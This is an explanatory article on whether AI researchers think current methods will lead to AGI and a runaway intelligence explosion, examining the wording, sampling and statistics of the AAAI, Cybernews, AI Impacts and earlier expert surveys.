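# Do AI researchers think runaway AI will follow from current methods? What expert surveys show

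## What is the claim, and what would count as support for it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, researchers built a separate system for each narrow problem. In recent years, a handful of companies have built general-purpose systems, chiefly large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect that such a system will then take over the design of its own successors, and that progress will no longer depend on people.

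Researchers disagree about whether any of this requires a scientific breakthrough. According to the incremental-engineering claim it does not: runaway and dangerous AI will follow from current methods through continued engineering, without a fundamental new idea. A good deal hangs on this. If a discovery stands between today's systems and dangerous ones, nobody can say when it will come, and it may never come. If only engineering stands between them, budgets and construction schedules set the pace. The claim has four parts:

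1. Sufficiency: current methods are enough to reach AGI.
2. Timing: AGI arrives within a period that matters for policy, say the next few decades.
3. Runaway: AI then improves itself faster and faster, until people no longer drive the process.
4. Danger: the result threatens harm on the scale of a catastrophe for humanity.

### Current methods and two readings of "engineering"

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly giving it examples, comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are enormous collections of text and the task is to predict the next fragment. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt,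 and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. All of this uses computing power, or "compute".

Companies spend so heavily on compute because the return has been fairly predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which doubling an input such as compute or data brings a consistent fractional improvement, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, explain. (Language models drafted most of that review, which the research organisation RAND published, and human researchers checked it. It is more useful as a map of positions than as evidence for any one of them.)

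"Continued engineering" can mean two things. On a strict reading, developers keep the present designs and training recipes and only add compute and data. On a broad reading, they also improve the approach with new training techniques, model-generated data, tools such as a code interpreter, and adjustments to the network's design. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. The strict reading counts only these two trends, which together multiply compute by 3.75 a year. The broad reading also counts better algorithms, which have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Including them brings the product to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 and call growth in "effective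 compute". If these trends last ten years, the total growth will be roughly 550,000-fold on the strict reading and ten-billion-fold on the broad one. However, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that progress under the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

The strict reading hardly describes what laboratories do. According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the gain from algorithms came from many small changes, and the defenders of sufficiency whom Sarma and colleagues describe assume such changes. The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked only about "scaling up" current approaches, so it only partly tests the broad reading.

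The broad reading has no clear boundary, though. Genewein and colleagues count the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, among the breakthroughs. Yet a transformer is still a neural network, and it learns through small adjustments to its weights, as earlier networks did. Someone who thought in 2016 that neural networks needed a fundamental new idea and someone who thought they needed only steady improvement could both cite the transformer as proof.

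It is also unclear whether a new idea would count if an AI system came up with it. Suppose engineering alone produces an AI system that is a competent researcher, and the system then discovers the missing principle. A breakthrough would have happened, but people would not have needed to make it. Sarma and colleagues record the sceptical reply that present architectures may be unable even to invent the ones that could reach AGI. A respondent who ticks "new ideas needed" may or may not share this scepticism.

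### What counts as AGI

The term AGI is equally vague. Musser writes in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning "has slipped" since only technical papers used it. Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also describe a psychological test battery that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Other definitions require a system to pursue goals independently or to automate AI research.

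Surveys can use the same term for different things. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The later AI Impacts surveys use the term for a much stricter standard. Forecasters also date different events. Computer scientists usually mean the day a capable system first exists, while economists usually mean the day its effects show up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

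### Where the idea of a runaway comes from

The idea is far older than current methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

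Good, however, thought that designing such a machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, so he did not hold the incremental-engineering claim. He offered a theory of how assemblies of brain cells embody meaning. He opened his essay by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he did not see it chiefly as a threat, though he thought a happy outcome required the machine to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

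"Unquestionably" was too strong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked instead how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies out when k is below one and grows when k is above one. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out three cases.

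In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so w units of work return only log(w) and reinvesting barely helps. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return about 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the next return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "combustion", k is just above one, as it arguably has been for the world economy, and growth accelerates gradually because no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of total progress. In the "explosion", k is far above one. The argument for the explosion is that people have gotten compound returns on farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms.

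Much of the debate's current vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

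The claim a survey tests depends on the wording its respondents see. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a two-part definition: AI develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially, and past a certain point the process sustains itself without human intervention. The second part is what mainly distinguishes the claim from current progress, since effective compute already grows exponentially with people in charge. Some theorists mean something stronger, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any real system to bend it into an S-shape well before that, but they say nobody knows where the bend would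 come.

### The view that fundamental ideas are missing

The best-known critics of the claim that current methods are sufficient for AGI still think AGI is possible. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. He proposes a different kind of network that learns abstract representations by observing the world instead of generating text token by token. Sarma and colleagues place him among the "paradigm shift advocates", most of whom still expect AGI to be built with neural networks. Gary Marcus is more sceptical and doubts how far neural networks can go at all. François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI. Soon after the prize began, he called language models a dead end on a podcast and complained that the money they absorb had set the field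 back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He said this before the current generation of models came out.

Defenders of sufficiency reply that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason why they should fail at any particular size. Critics can accept this, because a model may keep improving at predicting text and still fail on problems unlike anything in its training data. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat larger models' performance on unfamiliar tasks as the evidence that matters, but they concede that researchers have yet to design tests that separate real generalisation from skilful interpolation.

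### Why the parts come apart

A researcher can reject the claim that current methods are enough to produce runaway AI and still fear AI, because someone may find the missing idea at any time. The online essay *Foom & Doom 2*, for example, grants that current language models generally seem nice but focuses on the danger from another design, a form of reinforcement learning whose safety profile its author thinks is closer to that of the game-playing program MuZero.

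Other researchers accept that current methods are sufficient but do not expect a runaway. On the "persistent bottleneck" view that Sarma and colleagues describe, it could take a decade or more to get from AI that fully automates AI research to AI that far exceeds people, because algorithmic improvements meet diminishing returns or limits on hardware, data and theoretical insight slow progress. A runaway would not necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote that a sudden takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Danger also does not require AGI or a runaway if narrower systems can already do great harm in cyberattacks or biology.

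The number of researchers who accept one part of the claim does not show how many accept all of it. Suppose that 70 per cent accept each of the four parts. The 30 per cent who do not may be different people each time, and since four times 30 is 120, every researcher could reject at least one part. The share who accept all four could then be anything from zero to 70 per cent. To narrow that range, a survey has to ask respondents about the whole claim or track the same respondents' answers to every part. No known survey reports the share who accept all four.

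The form of the questions also makes the answers harder to interpret. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then asked how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the outcome would be. Even someone who thought the premise absurd could answer both questions. They also asked which research approaches might contribute most to reaching high-level machine intelligence, and 32.5 per cent of respondents chose "other method(s) currently completely unknown", while 39.6 per cent chose neural networks. Respondents could choose several approaches, and an approach can contribute without being sufficient, so neither figure shows how many thought current methods would be enough.

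### Which researchers, and how to add up their answers

Any claim about what "most serious AI researchers believe" depends on who counts as a serious AI researcher. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning venues. This rule is clear and produces a large sample, but it includes students and specialists who may never have thought hard about general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom instead wrote to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, and separately to the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic. Groups like these include researchers from traditions outside neural networks and people who may have little contact with the newest systems.

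Staff of the leading companies have that contact, often before the public does. They also tend to have money and careers at stake, and people who doubt that the work leads anywhere are less likely to take the job. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at such a company. They found some of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through recommendations. That method suits a study of how people reason, but it means the counts can't be read as shares of the profession.

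The choice of summary figure also affects how a survey's results look. Suppose that five researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent. The mean is 20 per cent, mostly because of one person; the other four average 4.5 per cent. The mean also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree, since it would still be 20 per cent if all five had given that answer. A reported share depends on the threshold chosen. Three of the five give at least 5 per cent, two give at least 10, and one thinks catastrophe more likely than not.

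The mean and median also differ for dates. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The available years ran from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean decades later. Müller and Bostrom left the seven respondents who answered "never" out of both averages, though only the mean required this, because a median can include "never" by ranking it after every date.

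A median or mean probability does not show what share of researchers accept the incremental-engineering claim. A group whose median is 5 per cent may include many people who are nearly certain of the claim, or none. Counting those who accept it requires a threshold, such as a probability above 50 per cent or of at least 10 per cent, and the choice can greatly change the count.

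## Do researchers think current methods are enough to reach general intelligence?

Most AI researchers who answered surveys on this question doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. In 2025, 76 per cent of those who answered an AAAI survey question thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. In October 2026, 52.4 per cent of a much smaller group said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Neither group was asked exactly whether continued engineering is enough, and respondents may disagree with one another more than these majorities suggest.

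### The AAAI survey

Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote a report on where the field is heading for the AAAI, a professional association, which also surveyed its wider community on the same topics. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67 per cent of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students. By region, 53 per cent of respondents were from North America, 20 per cent from Asia and 19 per cent from Europe.

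In the chapter on AGI, 76 per cent of those who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, a figure reported by the think tank Brookings and many news outlets. Brookings treats this as 76 per cent of all 475 respondents, but far fewer people may have answered, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics they answered questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent, or about 261 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 per cent, or about 147, answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as robots). If the AGI questions drew a similar turnout, the 76 per cent represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

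Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, warned readers about this self-selection. The same warning applies to questions about AGI, though the direction of the bias is hard to guess because such questions may attract both people who work towards AGI and people who are tired of hearing about it.

The chapter also reports that 77 per cent of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile ahead of directly pursuing AGI, which 23 per cent preferred, as Teun van der Weij noted on the forum LessWrong. This is little evidence of whether respondents think current methods are enough, because a researcher could believe that scaling will work and, for that reason, want the field to concentrate on something safer. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, a notable minority favoured halting AGI research until people can fully control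 such systems, but the majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

### What the 76 per cent rejected

"Scaling up" most naturally means doing more of the same, and TechSpot paraphrased the question that way. This matches the strict reading of the incremental-engineering claim. A researcher could therefore answer "unlikely" and still accept the claim on its broad reading, if they expect AGI to come from today's neural networks plus a better memory system and several improved training techniques.

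The AAAI panel interpreted the answers more broadly, as suggesting doubts about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient. But a paradigm can include many improvements other than scaling.

At most about 76 per cent of these respondents reject the broad reading. Anyone who thinks current methods will fall short even with better training techniques, tools and network designs must also think they will fall short without them, and so should have answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on either reading. But many who gave those answers may have been rejecting only plain scaling, so the share who reject the broad reading could be close to 76 per cent or far below it.

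Researchers who call an outcome "unlikely" may still give it a substantial probability. If the 76 per cent each gave scaling a one-in-five chance of producing AGI and the other 24 per cent gave it a 60 per cent chance, the average would be about 30 per cent. The published figure is compatible with both that average and an expert consensus that scaling will fail, and a government deciding how much to spend on precautions would treat the two very differently.

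News coverage changed the claim further. The headline in The Decoder narrowed the finding to language models, and Brookings described it as doubt about an approach that relies on predicting the next word. Both statements follow from the result, because someone who doubts that current approaches will scale to AGI must also doubt that language models will. But they make the doubt sound narrower than it was. Current approaches also include the reinforcement learning behind game-playing programs, and some people who have given up on language models put their hopes in that.

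IBM's *Beyond big models* erred in the other direction by stating that most of the researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. Yann LeCun, who wants to replace language models with a different kind of neural network, could agree with the 76 per cent and reject IBM's version of their view. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further still. A method can be insufficient for AGI and still be most of what AGI requires, in which case the field is on the right path.

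### Why the panel doubted scaling

The reasons in the AAAI report come from the panel and its invited contributors, and the survey's respondents may have had other reasons. The Decoder lists the panel's main ones: current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, and lack the structured memory for particular events that people have. The panel also says these systems reason poorly about cause and effect and have little understanding of the physical world.

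Poor planning is one weakness that might shrink as systems grow. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 37 per cent of the time. If larger models or better training cut the error rate to one in a thousand steps, the success rate rises to about 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the first system might conclude that it can't plan, even though the two systems differ only in reliability. Real tasks don't fit these assumptions exactly, since a system can notice and correct its errors, or repeat the same one every time. Still, poor planning today is weak evidence that planning needs a new idea.

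Continual learning is a better candidate for a real gap. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it. The model can still use the text it is given, but even a month of work doesn't change its weights. Making the network larger wouldn't fix this, because the limit comes from the training procedure. So if AGI has to learn on the job, the strict reading is probably wrong. The broad reading may still hold, because changing the procedure could turn out to be routine engineering, or developers could get by with tools that store notes and retrieve them later.

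It is less clear whether current methods can achieve causal reasoning. In the chapter on embodied AI, Mackworth argues that a system which only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together, whereas one that acts in the world can test what causes what, as a child does by pushing a cup off a table. On this view, language models learn from the wrong kind of experience, and more of it won't help. However, Mackworth says a body is sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning causal models. He also sees no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied systems that perform at human level, and he thinks researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks. His view is much more hopeful than one would expect from the 76 per cent figure in the same report.

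In its chapter on reasoning, the panel also worries that a language model's reasoning is only plausible, meaning that it is often right but not guaranteed to be. Classical AI programs, by contrast, apply explicit rules to symbols, and their conclusions are guaranteed when the premises are true and the rules are sound. Engineers use such programs to verify computer chip designs, for instance. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was AAAI's president and selected the panel, told IBM that AI still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks.

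AGI probably does not need reasoning that guarantees correct results, though. The chapter notes that people find such reasoning difficult, which is why programs that provide it are so useful. If AGI means matching people, good enough plausible reasoning should suffice. The survey's respondents seem to have leaned the same way, since only 37.4 per cent of those who took the reasoning questions thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning.

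Many researchers nevertheless thought that today's neural networks need to be combined with symbolic techniques, an older approach to AI. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8 per cent of those who answered said 50 per cent or more. It isn't clear what this percentage measures. A language model that writes a short program, runs it and reads the result already combines a neural network with a symbolic system, and one could credit the symbolic part with anything from almost none to almost all of the reasoning. Laboratories have added such tools as ordinary engineering. A respondent who answered "50 per cent" might see them as progress towards the symbolic reasoning they think current systems lack, or as a poor substitute for it.

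The chapter lists among its open questions whether AGI-level reasoning requires further breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

An earlier survey suggests that people in the field misjudge how popular the belief in scaling is. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents gave their own opinions and also predicted how others would answer, so the predictions could be compared with the actual responses.

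The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed scaling could solve real-world problems. They underestimated how many valued linguistic structure (explicit knowledge of grammar and the like) and inductive bias (the assumptions a designer builds into a system before it sees any data). The respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language problems require these, and on whether language models understand language.

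Solving real-world problems is probably easier than reaching AGI, so those who doubted that scaling could solve them would presumably have doubted that it leads to AGI as well. People who assert that most serious AI researchers believe scaling will get to AGI are usually guessing what the field thinks, as Michael and colleagues asked their respondents to do. Those respondents guessed badly wrong even though they belonged to the community they were describing. Believers in scaling may have seemed more numerous than they were because they produced the most visible results.

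The opinions are four years old and come from a single branch of AI. Researchers in that branch had particular reason to value linguistic structure, since many had spent their careers studying it. They might answer differently after using the systems of 2026.

### The Cybernews survey

The publication Cybernews ran a much more recent online survey. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, 103 researchers completed it between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers or preprints (papers posted before peer review) on AI or machine learning. Of the respondents, 43.7 per cent were from Europe, 26.2 per cent from Asia and 21.4 per cent from North America, a very different mix from AAAI's.

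Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the 103 respondents, 54 (52.4 per cent) said that reaching AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough, 20 (19.4 per cent) said that current methods are enough, and 27 (26.2 per cent) said that they might be.

This question fits the incremental-engineering claim better than AAAI's does. The claim is that AGI doesn't need a fundamental new idea, and the 54 said nearly the opposite. "Current methods" also need not mean only more compute and data. But the sample is weak evidence. Even if Cybernews had drawn the 103 at random from all eligible researchers, the 95 per cent margin of error would be almost ten percentage points either way. The true share who think a breakthrough is necessary could then be anywhere from 43 to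 62 per cent, so the survey wouldn't establish that they are a majority.

A margin of error also assumes a random sample, and it is unclear from Playtech's account how Cybernews found or invited its respondents, or how many people declined. An open link on social media would attract a very different group from an email to every author at a major conference. The timing may also have affected who responded. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, connects it with the tensions that followed the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had warned that AI might wipe out humanity. People with strong views in either direction had more reason than usual to respond.

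Comparing the 76 per cent of 2025 with the 52.4 per cent of 2026 doesn't show whether doubts have faded as systems improved, because the surveys polled different populations and offered different answers. Someone who gives current methods a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI would have told AAAI that success was "unlikely" and could have told Cybernews, without changing their mind, that current methods might be enough.

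Some respondents to the Cybernews survey think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but don't think it is far away. Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already exists (23) or expected it within two years (25) or in three to five years (20). Since 54 respondents (52.4 per cent) said that AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 must have given both answers. They presumably think that the breakthrough has happened or will happen soon, which makes the 52.4 per cent figure less reassuring.

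Alliancy reports that 69.6 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough beyond today's methods, about 17 more people than said so of AGI. These extra people must believe that current methods might produce human-level AI but not something far beyond it. That is a problem for the incremental-engineering claim, because a runaway has to continue past the human level. However, the survey did not separate breakthroughs by people from breakthroughs by AI, and a human-level AI might make the necessary breakthrough itself.

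### The dispute between company leaders and their critics

Heads of AI companies have generally sounded more confident than the respondents to these surveys. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025) that spending more on AI brings predictable gains. The news agency AFP reported in The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) that many researchers regarded talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, since these companies need investors, but that motive doesn't make their claims false. Academics who have spent decades on other approaches also have something to lose if scaling succeeds.

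Even if Altman is right that the gains are predictable, they are gains on some measure, and people who think current methods are enough still have to show that the measure leads to general intelligence. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, criticised the vast investments in scaling in remarks quoted by TechSpot, which summarises the researchers' view as one of diminishing returns. But diminishing returns don't by themselves refute the case for scaling, because scaling laws already describe them. Each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous compute, and the dispute is over whether developers can multiply compute enough times before the money or the data run out.

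The company leaders don't all agree with one another either. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI (Fortune, 2026). He said the gaps were in learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. Hassabis has commercial reasons to be optimistic, but most of the gaps he listed also appear in the AAAI report, which a largely academic panel produced ten months earlier. He and the panel seem to differ mainly over how hard the gaps will be to fix.

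Hassabis also sets an unusually high bar. He defines AGI as having every cognitive capability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He wants a system that can prove existing conjectures and also think of important new ones, which he considers much harder. By contrast, when OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", as Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) recounts. Brockman and Hassabis could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether current methods are enough for AGI. Much of the apparent dispute over that question comes from such differences in definition, and in a survey that doesn't define AGI, it looks like disagreement about methods.

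The sceptics have a good case against the strict reading. Continual learning is a plausible example of something that more compute and data won't provide, and even Hassabis expects to need more than scale. Their case against the broad reading is much weaker. They would have to show that no series of modest changes could close the gaps, and a list of current failings doesn't show that.

### What newer systems can tell us

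AI systems have improved a great deal since March 2025. GPT-5, which came out after the AAAI survey, more than doubled GPT-4's score on the psychological tests that Sarma and colleagues describe. In January 2026, Fortune reported that advanced systems had begun to tackle unproved mathematical conjectures. Anyone who answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey because they expected progress to stall was wrong about the period that followed.

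But this progress isn't a test of the strict reading, because developers changed their methods as well as their budgets from one commercial release to the next. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about 45 per cent of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If that is roughly right, nearly half of the progress since the survey could have come from something other than scaling in the strict sense. To isolate the effect of scale, a laboratory would have to train a series of models with the same training method, changing only their size and the amount of data, and test them all on unfamiliar problems.

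New methods don't improve every ability, either. Brookings reported in 2025 that one OpenAI model made up answers about 37 per cent of the time, down from nearly 60 per cent for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were meant to improve on such systems, but the latest ones made things up more often than their predecessors. A higher score on a mathematics test may therefore be weak evidence of progress in the other abilities that AGI requires.

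The newer results fit the broad reading better. Neural networks that still learn by adjusting weights now do things that many people thought would require something else. But the broad reading is also hard to refute because its boundary is unclear. A sceptic can describe reasoning models as the kind of departure from plain scaling that sceptics had asked for, while a defender can describe them as reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique, applied at a larger scale. For a fair test, both sides would need to write down beforehand which changes count as fundamental.

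Disagreement over whether current methods are enough might continue even after AGI arrives. In the Cybernews survey, 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it. So at least three respondents said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough. They may have answered carelessly or counted some recent advance as the fundamental breakthrough.

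## When do researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task?

In December 2024, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The date was 2098 for a similar question about occupations. Both figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016. How informative either date is depends on how AI Impacts words its questions and combines hundreds of conflicting answers into a single year.

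### How the survey works

Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that her team emails everyone who recently published at certain leading venues and whose address it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The venues were two machine-learning conferences in the first two rounds, and the team expanded the list to five conferences and a journal in 2023.

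The invitation is kept vague so that people with strong views on risk have no special reason to accept or decline. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work. It tested the questions beforehand by having people think aloud as they answered.

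The survey contains far more questions than anyone could answer in that time, so each respondent gets a random selection. Most questions go to between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents. In 2023, for example, each person estimated when machines would be able to do only four of 39 specific tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, the survey's term for machines that beat people at every task. Others estimated the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), its term for machines that could do every job.

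Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. A large difference between their answers probably comes from the questions. But no respondent estimated dates for both events, so nobody knows how many would have noticed a conflict between their own two answers, or which date they would then have changed.

For the 2024 round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts describes it on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The delay matters more than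 the size because these researchers answered before GPT-5 came out, and the newest figures in the series were about 21 months old when they appeared.

### The definitions and the dates

AI Impacts defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. This is a very high bar. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" includes more than intellectual tasks. A system that could do all desk work but could not wire a house would arguably count as AGI but not as HLMI.

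AI Impacts defines an occupation as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when this is true of every occupation. AI Impacts again asked respondents to ignore the advantages of being human and to judge whether automation would be feasible.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives those for the fourth. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent probability.

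| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

On this measure, the forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eight years passed in between, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. Nearly all of that shift came after the 2022 round, and most of it came between summer 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4.

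The larger list of venues probably doesn't explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published in the four new venues had similar opinions to those who published in the original two. They also tested the change among respondents who named years directly and found that it was too large to be explained by chance.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year, partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left little room for a 13-year shift. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the expected dates had moved later since then, while the date for HLMI had moved earlier. Researchers may have come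 to expect a single general system to acquire many abilities together, or their answers about something as abstract as HLMI may reflect the mood of the field more than their answers about specific tasks do.

### Why the two dates are so far apart

In all four survey rounds, the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than half a century before full automation of labor (FAOL). These forecasts are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation is a collection of tasks, then machines can also do every occupation, so HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL.

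Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording rather than substance. However, they quote the milder definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's survey. If AI Impacts had used that definition, the gap would hardly be surprising, since doing most jobs adequately is much easier than doing all of them better than people. The gap is puzzling because the definition AI Impacts used is so strict.

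Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than in the argument above. Running a hospital ward, for instance, might seem to take more than being able to do each task on a list. They also point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions.

One difference is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL respondents were free to allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI, which could make their 50 per cent date much later. If they saw a 40 per cent chance that some disaster would permanently prevent full automation, their overall probability would reach 50 per cent only when their probability assuming no disaster reached 83 per cent.

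This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fully account for the gap early in the forecast. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Under the same assumption of a 40 per cent chance of disaster, the undisrupted probability would have to reach about 17 per cent for the forecast to reach 10 per cent. The HLMI forecast rose from 10 to 50 per cent over 20 years, so the rise from 10 to 17 per cent would add only about three years, not the ten between these dates.

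The other difference is that the FAOL respondents had to consider particular jobs first. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. All occupations are automatable only when the hardest one is, so thinking about the hardest one probably leads respondents to give a later date. Someone asked about "every task" without this preparation may think of typical tasks and overlook the hardest ones. If so, the FAOL date is the more carefully considered of the two.

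In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences (77). Respondents may understand the difficulties of these jobs unusually well, or they may overrate the difficulty of their own work. Either way, many expect AI to be slow to take over much of the work it would need to do to improve itself without people.

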